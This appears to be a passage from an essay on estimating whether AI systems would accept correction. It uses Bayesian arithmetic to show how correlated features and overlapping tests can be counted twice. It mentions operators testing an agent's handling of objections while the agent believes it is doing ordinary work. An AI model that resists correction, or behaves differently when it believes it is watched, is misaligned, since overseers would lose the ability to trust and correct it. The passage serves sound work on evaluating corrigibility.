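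The absence of a common feature can be more informative than its presence. In the first example, 10 of the accepting systems and 20 of the others lack the feature, so learning that a system lacks it lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%. A forecaster may therefore learn more from finding that an important similarity does not hold than from confirming another one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

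Because each likeness seems to add a little, it is tempting to collect them. A system might have connected units, learn from examples, represent words by patterns of activity, make some humanlike mistakes and predict brain scans. If ten such features each had a ratio of 1.125 and were independent, together they would give

1.125¹⁰ = 3.2

and raise 50% to 76%, slightly more than passing the direct test.

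The features a forecaster counts aren't independent, because most of them follow from training a large neural network on human language. Once she knows a system was trained that way, she should expect the other features whether or not it would accept correction, so they add very little evidence. For each new feature, she has to ask how much more common it is in systems that would accept correction than in systems that wouldn't, comparing only systems that have the features she has already counted.

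Tests can also overlap. One pass raises the estimate from 50% to 75%, and a second pass on an independent test would raise it to 90%. But suppose the second test closely resembles the first, and that among systems that passed the first, 95% of the accepting ones and 80% of the others also pass the second. The second pass then raises the estimate from 75% to only 78%.

Moravec, Legg and Cotra all relied on computing power continuing to grow, and Cannell expected larger networks to do more. Computing power did keep growing, which helped all four forecasts, so their successes are not four separate confirmations that AI resembles the brain.

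A resemblance to the brain may also add little once operators have tested a system directly. If soft constraints matter only because they help a system understand objections, and operators have already watched the complaints agent handle 200 varied objections while it believed it was doing ordinary work, then learning that its network satisfies soft constraints shouldn't change their estimate much. The resemblance is more useful for a design that nobody has built yet, such as brain-like AGI, because operators can't test it.
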